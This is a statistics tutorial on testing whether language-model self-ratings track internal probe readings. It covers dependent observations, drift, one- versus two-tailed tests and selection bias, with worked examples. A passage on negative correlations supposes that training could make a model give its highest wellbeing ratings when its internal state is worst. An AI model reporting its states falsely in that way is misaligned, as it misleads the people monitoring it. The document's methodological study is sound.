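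If the model can answer in a single token, Miller suggests using the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampled answers, which removes the second term. Martorell's expected-value ratings do the same for self-reports. Repeating the question on the same transcript would return the same number, so a new observation requires a new transcript.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library that includes clustered errors for model evaluations, describes every routine it implements as decades old. It attributes Miller's factor of three to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller measured it on different questions about shared passages.

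### Two quantities that drift

Clustering makes r less precise. A trend over the turns of a conversation can be a worse problem, because it can create a correlation between unrelated quantities.

The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate in England and Wales had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of marriages performed in the Church of England, because both happened to be falling.

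Conversations are much shorter, but the same thing can happen over ten turns. Suppose a probe score and a rating each rise by 0.2 per turn, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, so the trend adds 0.2² × 8.25 = 0.33 to the variance of each quantity, for a total of 1.33. The trend also gives them a covariance of 0.33. The correlation is therefore 0.33 / 1.33 ≈ 0.25, even though the two quantities are related only through the turn number.

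Collecting more conversations makes this worse. Every conversation contains the same trend, so r stays near 0.25 while its p-value shrinks towards zero. Treating each conversation, rather than each turn, as one observation doesn't remove the trend.

Quantities can also wander without any common trend. In a *random walk*, each value is the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two long, unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a single long conversation could easily show a strong correlation by chance. This chance correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it tends to cancel out over many conversations, unlike the effect of a shared trend.

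In real data, self-reports and internal measurements can drift in opposite directions. Averaged over Martorell's eight models, the wellbeing rating rises by 0.70 points from turn 1 to turn 10, while the wellbeing probe score falls by 0.63 standard deviations. In two of the models, the rating and the probe score are negatively associated before adjusting for turn and positively associated afterward.

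### Within and between conversations

Differences between conversations can also hide or reverse an association. In this invented example, a researcher reads a happiness probe and asks the model for a rating at three turns in each of three conversations.

| Conversation | Probe scores | Ratings | Mean probe score | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a spreadsheet, friendly user | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 8 |
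| B: a recipe, neutral user | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C: a birthday party, rude user | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5 | 8 | 4 |

Within each conversation, the rating rises by one point whenever the probe score does, so r = 1. Across the three conversation means, r = −1, because the vocabulary of a birthday party raises the probe score while the rude user lowers the ratings. Pooling all nine points gives r = −0.71, which suggests that the model reports less happiness when its probe score is higher, although the opposite is true within each conversation. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

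A researcher who claims that ratings track a state as it changes needs to show that the ratings and the internal measurement are correlated within conversations. The pooled coefficient mixes this correlation with the one between conversations, in proportions that depend on how much of the variance lies at each level. If the conversations cover very different topics, the differences between conversations can dominate the pooled coefficient.

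It is less clear what to do about the drift. If a model's state declined as a conversation grew longer and its ratings declined with it, the ratings would be tracking the state, and adjusting for turn would remove this evidence. But the length of the transcript could also lower both independently. A shared trend is also only one comparison of two directions, which would agree half the time by chance. Fluctuations around the trend provide many more comparisons, so they are better evidence, even if they leave out part of what a user would want to know.

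Someone who wants to find the few conversations among thousands in which a model was doing badly needs self-reports and internal measurements to correlate across conversations. The topic of conversation could easily produce such a correlation by affecting both. Martorell reads the probe at the start of the model's first reply, when the model has seen only the first user message. Across conversations, the probe reading's correlation with the model's self-rating was 0.27 for topics written to bring out one end of a concept, such as sadness, and 0.13 for everyday topics. He attributes most of the overall correlation at this point to the topics written to bring out a concept.

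### Ways to handle dependent observations

The simplest remedy is to replace each conversation with its mean probe score and mean rating. Forty conversations then give 40 points, and the ordinary formulas apply as long as the conversations are independent. In the invented example, the correlation between these means would be −1. Averaging tests only the association between conversations, so it can't support a claim about changes within them.

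To test for changes within conversations, one can calculate a slope for each conversation and check whether the 40 slopes average to zero. Each slope is a noisy estimate from ten turns, but the test requires only that the slopes be independent. In the first version of his study, Martorell used tests of this kind when a more elaborate model failed.

*Repeated-measures correlation*, which Bakdash and Marusich presented in *Repeated Measures Correlation* (2017), uses all the turns at once. It subtracts each conversation's mean from its values and correlates what remains. This is equivalent to fitting parallel lines, one per conversation, each with its own height. In the invented example, the resulting correlation is 1. With 40 conversations of ten turns, the test has 40 × 9 − 1 = 359 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise. That number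 is right only if the slope is the same in all conversations and the noise in one turn is unrelated to the noise in the next. The method doesn't remove drift shared by the conversations unless the researcher also subtracts the mean across conversations at each turn.

A *mixed-effects model* can separate the two associations and the drift. For turn t of conversation c, with rating y and probe score x, one suitable version is

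$$y_{ct} = \beta_0 + \beta_W (x_{ct} - \bar{x}_c) + \beta_B \bar{x}_c + \gamma \log t + u_c + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

β<sub>W</sub> is the slope within conversations, β<sub>B</sub> is the slope between them, and γ log t models the drift. The *random intercept* u<sub>c</sub> lets each conversation have its own typical rating, and ε<sub>ct</sub> is the remaining noise. Many analyses include u<sub>c</sub> but give x a single slope, which is a weighted average of β<sub>W</sub> and β<sub>B</sub>, so including a random intercept doesn't guarantee that a result is about changes within conversations.

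The model's estimates depend on how it represents drift across turns. Martorell uses the logarithm of the turn number because it fits better than a straight line for all four concepts, and the probe scores change most between the first two turns. He also lets the drift differ between conversations. If the assumed curve is wrong, the slope for the probe includes some of the shared drift. The standard errors also rely on the remaining noise being independent from turn to turn.

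*Bootstrapping* avoids most of these assumptions about form. The researcher draws 40 conversations at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn conversation keeps all its turns. The researcher computes r on the new sample, repeats the whole process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the r values as a confidence interval. Drawing single turns instead would break up the conversations and again give the interval for 400 independent points.

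A bootstrap should resample the largest groups of observations that share something. In Martorell's study, eight models each hold one conversation on each of the same 100 topics. A topic that raises ratings in one model may raise them in the others, so he resamples whole topics, keeping all eight conversations on each. The bootstrap still assumes that topics are independent, and its intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few groups.

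A permutation test can also deal with the drift. The researcher randomly pairs the probe scores from each conversation with the ratings from another, keeping the turns in order, and repeats this many times. The shuffled data have the same drift as the original. In the earlier example of two rising quantities, the shuffled correlations would centre on 0.25, so an observed correlation of 0.25 would be unremarkable. The p-value is the share of shuffled correlations at least as far from that centre as the observed one. The test shows whether ratings match the probe scores from their own conversation better than those from other conversations. It requires conversations of equal length that could plausibly have been swapped, and it doesn't show whether the association lies within conversations or between them.

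### Seeds, prompts and models

The right sample size also depends on what a researcher wants to generalise to. Hurlbert argues that pseudoreplication often results from sampling a narrower space than the hypothesis covers.

If Dadfar's 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B all start from the same prompt, they differ only in their *random seed*, the starting value for the random choices between tokens. They then count as 50 independent observations for the claim that further runs of that prompt on that model would show the same correlation, but as only one observation for a claim about prompts that request self-examination in general.

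Anthropic's interviews raise the same issue. If the coefficient of 0.40 is meant to describe only the 41 questions that Anthropic wrote, the questions are fixed and repeated interviews make the estimate more precise. If it is meant to describe how Mythos 5 would rate its circumstances in general, the questions are a sample and the design effect applies. The design effect calculation treats the questions as random draws, although Anthropic chose them deliberately. In the first version of Martorell's study, the simulated user was also fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in all 40 conversations, so the data can't be used to estimate how much the results would change with human users.

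Claims about language models in general need many models, which are the hardest observations to collect. Martorell describes his averages over eight models as inferences about those models only. Three are LLaMA models, four are Gemma and one is Qwen. If all eight showed an association of the same sign and were independent, the two-tailed p-value would be 2/2⁸ ≈ 0.008. If models from the same family always showed the same sign, there would be only three independent observations, and the p-value would be 2/2³ = 0.25. The true value presumably lies in between, but estimating how similar models within a family are would require data from several more families.

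## One-tailed and two-tailed tests

In a *two-tailed test*, a large correlation of either sign counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. In a *one-tailed test*, only a large correlation of the sign the researcher named in advance counts. The tails are the two ends of the bell-shaped distribution of correlations that repeated studies would produce if the null hypothesis were true.

### One result under both tests

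Suppose a researcher holds 50 independent conversations with a model, asks for a happiness rating in each, and finds r = 0.26 between the ratings and the happiness probe scores. If the true correlation were zero, repeated studies of this size would give values of r centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. About 3.4% of these values would be 0.26 or higher, and another 3.4% would be −0.26 or lower. A two-tailed test adds both shares, so p ≈ 0.068. A one-tailed test for a positive correlation uses only the upper share, so p ≈ 0.034. At the 5% level, the correlation is therefore significant only under the one-tailed test.

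The two-tailed test has the null hypothesis that the true correlation is zero, while the one-tailed test has the null hypothesis that it is zero or negative. The one-tailed p-value calculation still assumes a true correlation of zero, because a negative true correlation would produce a high r less often.

A two-tailed test at the 5% level puts 2.5% in each tail, while a one-tailed test puts all 5% in one. This lowers the value that a positive r has to reach:

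| Independent observations | Two-tailed threshold | One-tailed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.40 | 0.34 |
| 50 | ±0.28 | 0.24 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.17 |
| 200 | ±0.14 | 0.12 |
| 400 | ±0.10 | 0.08 |

For positive correlations, the choice of test affects significance only when r falls between the one-tailed and two-tailed thresholds. Neither test corrects for dependence between observations. In the earlier example, 400 turns carried as much information as 74 independent points, so the one-tailed threshold is about 0.19, rather than the 0.08 that would apply to 400 independent points.

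The 95% confidence interval for r = 0.26 runs from −0.02 to 0.50. The one-tailed test corresponds to a one-sided interval from 0.03 to 1, which excludes zero only because it has no upper limit below the maximum possible correlation.

### Choosing the tail after seeing the sign

The one-tailed threshold gives a 5% error rate only if the researcher chose the tail before seeing the data. Suppose the researcher looks at the sign of r first and then tests the matching tail. If the true correlation is zero, 5% of studies will give an r above 0.24 and another 5% an r below −0.24. The researcher will call both significant, so the real error rate is 10%.

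The false positive rate is the same if the researcher starts with a two-tailed test and switches to a one-tailed test only when it fails, since every r beyond ±0.24 still ends up significant. The rate is lower, at 7.5%, if the researcher plans and uses a one-tailed test for a positive correlation but would also report a negative correlation that passed the usual two-tailed threshold. This adds the lower 2.5% of the null distribution to the upper 5%.

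Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009), in *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework*, describe how an author with a two-tailed p of 0.08 may be tempted to quietly invent a prediction, redo the test with one tail and report 0.04. *The Search for Significance*, a study of published p-values in experimental psychology, points out that readers can't verify that the choice came before the data. A statistics page from East Carolina University, *One-Tailed NHST*, warns that readers will be most suspicious when a result is significant with one tail but not with two, as with r = 0.26. A dated record of the tail, made before data collection, would show that the choice came first. Other analysis choices made after seeing the data can also raise the error rate, and recording the tail doesn't prevent that.

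### What a planned one-tailed test gains

A one-tailed test needs about 154 independent observations to detect a true correlation of 0.2 with 80% power, compared with the 194 given earlier for a two-tailed test. The ratio agrees with the 79% that Lakens (2016) gives for comparisons of two means. For a study that stops at 50 observations, testing one tail improves on the chances of a significant result given earlier:

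| True correlation | Two-tailed | One-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 17% |

A one-tailed test gains power only if the researchers predicted the right sign. If the true correlation is −0.3, a one-tailed test for a positive correlation will almost never give a significant result.

Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, argues that psychologists should use one-tailed tests more often, provided they clearly pre-register them. A pre-registered one-tailed test has the same false-positive rate as a two-tailed test and more power. This gain matters less with language models, where extra observations are easy to collect. Forty more conversations on new topics would increase power and also narrow the confidence interval, which switching to a one-tailed test can't do.

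### The argument for testing one tail

Self-report research seems a natural place for one-tailed tests. The argument goes like this:

1. If the ratings are a valid report of happiness and the probe reads happiness, the two correlate positively.
2. A negative correlation refutes the validity of the ratings as much as a zero correlation does.
3. A researcher who wants to know whether the ratings are valid therefore needs to look only for positive correlations.

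The claim that a valid report correlates positively assumes that a higher probe score means more happiness. Because **v** and −**v** separate happy from sad text equally well, the researcher has to *orient* the probe, which means deciding which end is the happy one. In *Don't Ask*, the eight-model version of Martorell's study, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) orient each happiness probe without using any ratings. They point it from the activations of sad answers towards those of happy ones.

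Other methods, such as principal component analysis, give no such orientation. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, but the sign of each direction is arbitrary. If a researcher picks the sign that makes the probe agree with the ratings, every correlation will be positive. A one-tailed test will then flag 10% of unrelated pairs, just as it does when the researcher picks the tail afterwards. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the sign using separate data.

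Sometimes the meaning of the self-report doesn't determine which sign to expect either. Dadfar paired words with internal measurements according to what the words mean. For "loop" and autocorrelation, a positive sign is the natural guess because both involve repetition. He also paired "mirror", in Qwen 2.5-32B, with the strength of slow swings in the activation norm. A mirror might suggest a still surface, and so slow changes, or an image thrown rapidly back and forth, and so fast ones. Dadfar found r = 0.62 in 50 runs, which is significant with either test. An r of 0.26 would have been significant at the 0.05 level only with a one-tailed test, and using that test would have been justified only if he had predicted the sign beforehand and had a reason for the prediction.

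Whether a negative correlation is as bad as a zero one depends on how the ratings will be used. A user who wants to take them at face value should reject them in both cases. But at a correlation of −0.45, ratings and probe scores share 20% of their variance, the same as at +0.45, whereas at zero the ratings don't help a linear model predict the scores.

Training a model to deny distress could make its self-reports correlate negatively with internal measurements. If training penalised complaints most heavily in the conversations that were hardest on the model, the model might give its highest ratings when its happiness score is lowest. These ratings would be false as descriptions, but someone who knew about the reversal could still use them to learn about the model's state. Anyone concerned about the model's welfare would also want to know that training had produced this pattern.

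The same distinction affects control experiments. In texts about outside subjects, Dadfar found correlations of −0.09 for "mirror" and −0.14 for "expand" with the slow swings, and he concludes that both associations vanished. With 25 texts for each word, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. A correlation of −0.45, however, would have had a two-tailed p of about 0.02, and it would have been wrong to say that the association had vanished.

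Now suppose the researcher with 50 conversations had predicted a positive correlation, chosen a one-tailed test, and found r = −0.45. A two-tailed test gives p ≈ 0.001. The one-tailed p is 1 minus half the two-tailed value, or about 0.9995. *Failing the Future*, a report on three failed replications of an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, uses one-tailed tests as Bem did, and states that no result in the unpredicted direction could therefore be significant, however extreme.

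Most researchers who found a correlation of −0.45 would investigate it. They would check the probe's orientation, look for a conversation topic that affected both quantities, and perhaps consider whether the model had been trained to deny the state. Because they would treat a negative correlation differently from a zero one, it doesn't follow that only the upper tail matters. Martorell and Bianchi oriented all their probes in advance and still found two significant negative associations between interest ratings and interest probe scores.

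### Conditions in the literature

Methodologists have argued about one-tailed tests since the 1950s. An education article, *Misuse of one-tailed Test in Research*, lists three criteria that the psychologist H. D. Kimmel proposed in 1957. Applied to ratings and probe scores, they give the following results:

- **A difference in the unpredicted direction would be psychologically meaningless.** A negative correlation between ratings and probe scores has at least one meaningful explanation, trained denial.
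- **A result in the unpredicted direction would never lead to different behaviour from a finding of no difference.** This fails for a developer who would investigate a negative correlation. It could hold for one who is only deciding whether cheap ratings can replace probe readings in a monitoring system, and who will keep the probe unless the correlation is positive.
- **The prediction follows from a psychological theory, and no coexisting theory predicts the opposite.** The theory that models report their states predicts a positive correlation. The theory that training rewards cheerfulness in bad situations predicts a negative one, and neither is far-fetched.

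Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010), in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, propose a reporting rule based on a similar idea. They argue that researchers who use a one-tailed test should explain in the article why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction no differently from a small, non-significant difference in the expected one. For most studies of self-reports, this explanation would be hard to write.

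Hurlbert and Lombardi argue that one-tailed tests are rarely appropriate in any discipline. They surveyed the 1989 and 2005 volumes of *Animal Behaviour* and *Oecologia* and found one-tailed tests in more than 24% and 13% of articles, respectively. By their account, none of these tests had a logical justification. They think researchers confuse research hypotheses with statistical ones. "Ratings follow the model's state" is a research hypothesis, and it may well predict a sign. But a significance test only summarises certain properties of a dataset, and a dataset can have a correlation of either sign whatever the researcher expected.

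On the other side, *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* argues that a test should match the hypothesis. It cites reviews in which over 90% of about 2,700 published hypotheses specified a direction, and it calls a two-sided test inconsistent with such a hypothesis when theory is strong enough to suggest the direction. That condition is hard to meet here because there is still little theory about why a model gives one rating rather than another, and the negative associations in Martorell and Bianchi's data contradicted a reasonable prediction.

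*Updating the Debate on One- versus Two-Tailed Tests* (1999) recommends a compromise: a two-tailed test with unequal tails, which can have almost the power of a one-tailed test and still allow a decision in the unpredicted direction. For example, a researcher could put 4.5% in the upper tail and 0.5% in the lower. With 50 observations, r would then be significant above about 0.24 or below about −0.36. The chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would be 38%, compared with 40% for the one-tailed test, and a result of −0.45 would be significant. The researcher has to choose the split before seeing the data, for the same reason as with a one-tailed test.

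### Claiming a sign from a two-tailed test

Some researchers use a one-tailed test because they think a two-tailed test can't support a claim about the correlation's sign. Read literally, the two-tailed null hypothesis is that the correlation is zero, so rejecting it doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, instead read the test as helping to decide whether the true correlation is positive or negative, because they regard a null hypothesis of exactly zero as unrealistic. In *Three-Decision Methods* (Rice and Krakauer, 2023), the researcher asserts a positive sign, asserts a negative sign, or makes no decision.

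When r is positive and the two-tailed p is below 0.05, a researcher can legitimately conclude that the correlation is positive. Suppose the true correlation is very slightly negative. With 50 observations, r will exceed +0.28 in just under 2.5% of studies, and less often if the true correlation is further below zero. The same holds with the signs reversed. A researcher who asserts the sign of r whenever the two-tailed p is below 0.05 will therefore assert the wrong sign in at most 2.5% of studies.

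The 2.5% is a share of all studies, though, not of the significant ones. If the true correlation is 0.01, about 5% of studies with 50 observations will be significant, and about 42% of those will have the wrong sign. Rice and Krakauer judge a test by the losses from its possible outcomes, and the usual 5% level corresponds to treating a sign error as 40 times as bad as making no decision. They calculate that a standard test with less than about 12% power does worse on average than ignoring the data and making no decision. A two-tailed test on 50 observations has 11% power when the true correlation is 0.1, so by this standard it isn't worth running for a correlation that small.

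Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, accepts that researchers can claim that a correlation is positive or negative after testing both tails, but says they should halve the p-value. On this view, the researcher has tested two separate hypotheses, "the correlation isn't positive" and "the correlation isn't negative". Each test can use the full 5% level, even in exploratory work. Rubin would therefore let the researcher with r = 0.26 report p = 0.034 and claim a positive correlation, even if they hadn't predicted one.

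This is consistent with the 10% error rate above, because the two rates count different things. The error rate is 5% for each hypothesis about sign, but if two quantities are unrelated, a researcher who is ready to announce either sign will announce one in 10% of studies. Readers of a literature full of such announcements need to know the 10%, because a spurious correlation is misleading whether it is positive or negative. Rubin also says explicitly that this reasoning doesn't justify using the halved p-value to support "ratings and probe scores are associated". That claim doesn't specify a sign, so the correct p-value is the two-tailed 0.068.

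### Which tails the self-report studies use

Many authors don't report whether their tests were one-tailed or two-tailed. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* automatically extracted test directions from articles and found none in 86%. Only 4% explicitly reported a one-tailed test. Pillemer (1991), in *One- versus two-tailed hypothesis tests in contemporary educational research*, had already criticized this and asked for complete reporting.

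A reader can often recover the tail from the published numbers. Software usually converts r into

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with the t distribution, a slightly wider version of the bell curve. Dadfar mentions a two-tailed test only when calculating statistical power. In one analysis he reports r = 0.29 and p = 0.038 from 50 runs, for "pulse" words and slow swings in the norm. The formula gives t = 2.10, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.041 with two tails and 0.021 with one. Since r is rounded, his figure fits two tails and rules out one.

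The "pulse" result also shows that the choice of tail can decide whether a correlation is significant. Longer runs produce larger values of this measurement, and once Dadfar corrected for length, the two-tailed p rose to 0.052. A one-tailed test would have given about 0.026, but Dadfar kept the two-tailed test and reports the result as null. He notes that it is also not significant with Spearman's rho.

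Martorell and Bianchi do not say in the main text whether their tests of association were one-tailed or two-tailed. They report two significant negative associations, which a one-tailed test for positive associations could not have produced, so their analysis must have tested for both signs. They also report steering effects that moved the rating in the expected direction, which occurred in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, separately from significant effects in the opposite direction.

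One of their checks does look one-tailed. To validate the probes, they steered each model towards and away from a state, and a judge model picked the response that better expressed it. The judge beat chance for every model and concept, with a minimum accuracy of 0.63 and a maximum corrected p-value of 0.026. If each accuracy comes from 60 comparisons (20 messages at three steering strengths), 0.63 means 38 correct choices. The probability of getting 38 or more right by guessing is 0.026, the same as the reported p-value, while the two-tailed value is 0.052. With a two-tailed test, the weakest of the 32 results would have narrowly missed significance. A one-tailed test is easier to defend here than for ratings, because the construction of the probe had already fixed the sign. Still, it would have been useful to know if a judge reliably chose the wrong response.

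Neither study appears to use a one-tailed test for the association between self-reports and internal measurements. The Mythos 5 card reports its correlations without p-values, so the choice between one-tailed and two-tailed tests doesn't arise there.

### Overclaiming about sign

*Overclaiming about sign* means treating evidence about whether a correlation is positive as evidence for something stronger, or claiming a sign that the data haven't settled. It usually happens in one of three ways.

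A significant positive association can still be weak. Martorell and Bianchi found a positive association between wellbeing ratings and probe scores from before the question in all eight models, significant in six. That is good evidence about the sign in those models. But across all the positive and significant associations in this analysis, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variance in the ratings on average. "Ratings are positively associated with the probed state" is accurate, but most readers would take "ratings track the state" to mean a much closer relation.

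A one-tailed p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence, not confirmation. The researcher with r = 0.26 and a planned one-tailed test can report a significant result, but even if the true correlation were exactly 0.26, a second study of 50 conversations would reach one-tailed significance only about 57% of the time. Hurlbert and Lombardi attribute much of the appeal of one-tailed tests to the fixed threshold. They would stop dividing results into significant and non-significant, so that a p-value slightly above 0.05 would be read almost the same way as one slightly below it.

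When a correlation isn't significant, being "in the predicted direction" is only weak support for the prediction. Suppose 50 conversations give r = 0.10, with a two-tailed p of 0.49. The sign matches the prediction, but it would also match in half of all studies of unrelated quantities. If the true correlation were 0.2, about 92% of studies of this size would give a positive r. Learning only that r is positive therefore favours a correlation of 0.2 over none by 92 to 50, so someone who started with even odds between the two should move to about 65% for 0.2.

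A significant result supports a theory less than it seems to if the theory predicts only the sign of a correlation. Lykken (1968) points out in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* that correlations are never exactly zero, so nearly every one becomes significant with a large enough sample. A false theory that predicts a sign then has about an even chance of a significant result in the predicted direction. "Ratings will correlate positively with the happiness probe" is such a prediction. A theory that also predicted the correlation's size, or a higher correlation with the happiness probe than with the interest probe, would be less likely to succeed by chance, so its success would be stronger evidence for it.

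### Wording for three results

These examples use the 50 independent conversations and the 5% level. Each includes the confidence interval and names the tail.

For a significant result:

Ratings and happiness probe scores were positively correlated (r = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.57, two-tailed p = 0.013). The correlation could be anywhere from very weak to fairly strong.

For a borderline result, the wording can follow the paraphrase of Jones and Tukey that Gelman (2023), in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, quotes, in which the sign is "not yet determined":

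> The estimated correlation was positive, but the data do not establish the sign of the true correlation (r = 0.26, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.50, two-tailed p = 0.068).

If the researcher had planned one tail, the report should give both p-values. The psychologist Hans Eysenck asked for this in 1960, on the grounds that the one-tailed probability includes the researcher's opinion about the sign:

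> We chose a one-tailed test for a positive correlation before collecting the data. The correlation was significant (r = 0.26, one-tailed p = 0.034, two-tailed p = 0.068), but the evidence for a positive correlation is weak.

For a reversed result after a two-tailed test:

> Contrary to our prediction, ratings and happiness probe scores were negatively correlated (r = −0.45, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to −0.20, two-tailed p = 0.001).

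After a one-tailed test, the researcher can't claim the same result as significant, but shouldn't hide it either:

> The planned one-tailed test gave no evidence of a positive correlation (p > 0.999). The estimated correlation was negative (r = −0.45, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to −0.20). We had not planned to test for a negative correlation, so we will test for one on new conversations.

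## Hypotheses chosen after the data are seen

Choosing the direction of a one-tailed test after seeing the sign of a correlation doubles the false positive rate. A researcher can also choose among many layers, probes, ways of averaging over tokens and rules for excluding odd conversations. If the data influence these choices, the p-value can understate the chance of a false positive by much more than a factor of two.

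### Post hoc hypotheses, HARKing and forking paths

A *post hoc hypothesis* is one that a researcher chooses or alters after looking at the data used to test it. Suppose a researcher looks through 50 conversations and notices that happiness ratings seem to rise with the score of an interest probe. The idea may be worth following up, but a test on the same 50 conversations is almost bound to support it, because the researcher picked it for its fit to them.

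*HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a post hoc hypothesis as if it had come before the results. Kerr (1998) reports survey data suggesting that at least some forms are common and that many researchers consider them inappropriate. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes three forms. In the example, these would be claiming to have predicted the link with interest, searching the literature afterwards for a theory that predicts it and presenting that theory as the starting point, or leaving out an original prediction about the happiness probe that failed.

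Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, argues that critics have overstated or failed to demonstrate the harm of hypothesizing after the results are known. Readers can judge the reasoning behind a hypothesis without knowing when someone thought of it, but they need to know this to interpret a p-value, which describes how often a fixed procedure would give such a result by chance.

In *undisclosed flexibility*, the researcher varies the analysis rather than the hypothesis. For example, they might average the probe score over all tokens, then try the last token only, then drop two odd conversations, and report only the version that is significant. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn made the problem widely known in 2011. People also call it p-hacking or *researcher degrees of freedom*.

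In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because they suggest deliberate searching, so researchers who ran only one analysis conclude that they have nothing to worry about. Gelman and Loken use *forking paths* for the problem that arises when a researcher runs a single reasonable analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently.

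One of Gelman and Loken's examples is Daryl Bem's experiment on extrasensory perception, in which 100 students tried to guess the future positions of images. Bem found a significant result for erotic pictures but not for others. He said that he had predicted this and hadn't explored the data, and Gelman and Loken don't dispute his account. But he could have explained a better result in the second half of the trials as learning, or a better result in the first half as fatigue, so any of these patterns could have supported the same theory.

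| | What depends on the data | What the report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed post hoc hypothesis | The hypothesis | Nothing |
| HARKing | The hypothesis | That it came after the results |
| Undisclosed flexibility | Which of several analyses the researcher reports | The other analyses |
| Forking paths | Which single analysis the researcher runs | The analyses that other data would have prompted |

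Forking paths are the hardest to correct for, because nobody can list every analysis a researcher might have run. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, explains that analyses that were not run count as additional tests and so raise the error rate. He evaluates remedies that include a stricter significance level and sensitivity analyses, which repeat the test under other reasonable choices. Gelman and Loken add that the problem would be minor with large true differences, large samples and precise measurements.

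### Selecting the strongest correlation

Selection makes false positives more likely and also exaggerates the size of correlations. The best-known case comes from brain imaging. A scanner divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called *voxels* and estimates the activity in each. By 2009, researchers were reporting correlations above 0.8 between this activity and people's scores for personality or emotion.

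In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) found the reported correlations too high to be plausible. If the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8 and the scans 0.7, even a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.74 on average. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their results, and 53 answered. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data.

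Selecting measurements because they correlate with a score, and then reporting that correlation, produces strong correlations even in pure noise. Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of random numbers. The voxels that passed the threshold correlated very highly with an equally random behavioural score, and the scatterplot looked convincing. They also compared the temperature on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days. When they averaged only the stocks that correlated strongly with the temperature, they got a correlation of −0.87.

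Researchers studying a language model can similarly fit a happiness probe at each of 80 layers and report the layer whose score correlates best with the ratings, or select the best of several probes or activation metrics. The table gives the median of the largest absolute correlation when every true correlation is zero and the candidates are independent.

| Number of candidates | Largest r with 50 observations | Largest r with 1,000 observations |
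|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 80 layers offer far fewer than 80 independent chances. More observations help a great deal.

The simplest remedy is to use different data for selection and measurement. A researcher with 1,000 conversations can use 500 to choose the layer and the other 500 to calculate r. If the conversations in the two halves are independent, selection can't inflate that r. Vul and colleagues recommend this, or choosing the brain region without looking at its correlation with behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi's happiness probes, built without any ratings, meet the same standard.

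Several critics thought Vul and colleagues had gone too far. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defends searching the whole brain as a valid one-step way to find regions with reliable correlations. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, call the case overstated and say that neuroimagers already knew they had to account for multiple tests. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agrees that the correlations are grossly inflated but mainly blames small samples combined with strict significance thresholds.

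These positions are partly compatible. With a proper correction for the number of voxels, a significant result is good evidence that some correlation exists, but the coefficient is still exaggerated on average, as in any small study selected for significance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning from brain scans to neural networks, where probing and other methods can produce plausible explanations even when a network's weights are random.

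### Dadfar's word families

Dadfar's February 2026 study raises most of these problems in one dataset. He calculated six activation metrics at layer 5 for each of the 50 self-examination runs of Llama 3.1 70B, then correlated word counts with the metrics across runs. "Shimmer" words rarely appeared until he steered the model along a direction associated with self-examination, so he studied them in 70 pairs of runs, each with one steered run and one unsteered run. He also ran the protocol 50 times on Qwen 2.5-32B, a model from another developer.

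As a control, he had the models write 25 texts for each of five word families, on outside subjects that would naturally bring out the same words.

| Words | Activation metric | r in self-examination | r without outliers | Spearman's rho | r on outside subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: loop | Autocorrelation of the norm | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Llama: surge | Largest norm | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
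| Llama, steered: shimmer | Fluctuation of the norm | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.31 | not given |
| Qwen: mirror | Slow swings of the norm | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| Qwen: expand | Slow swings of the norm | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Qwen: resonance | Largest norm | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

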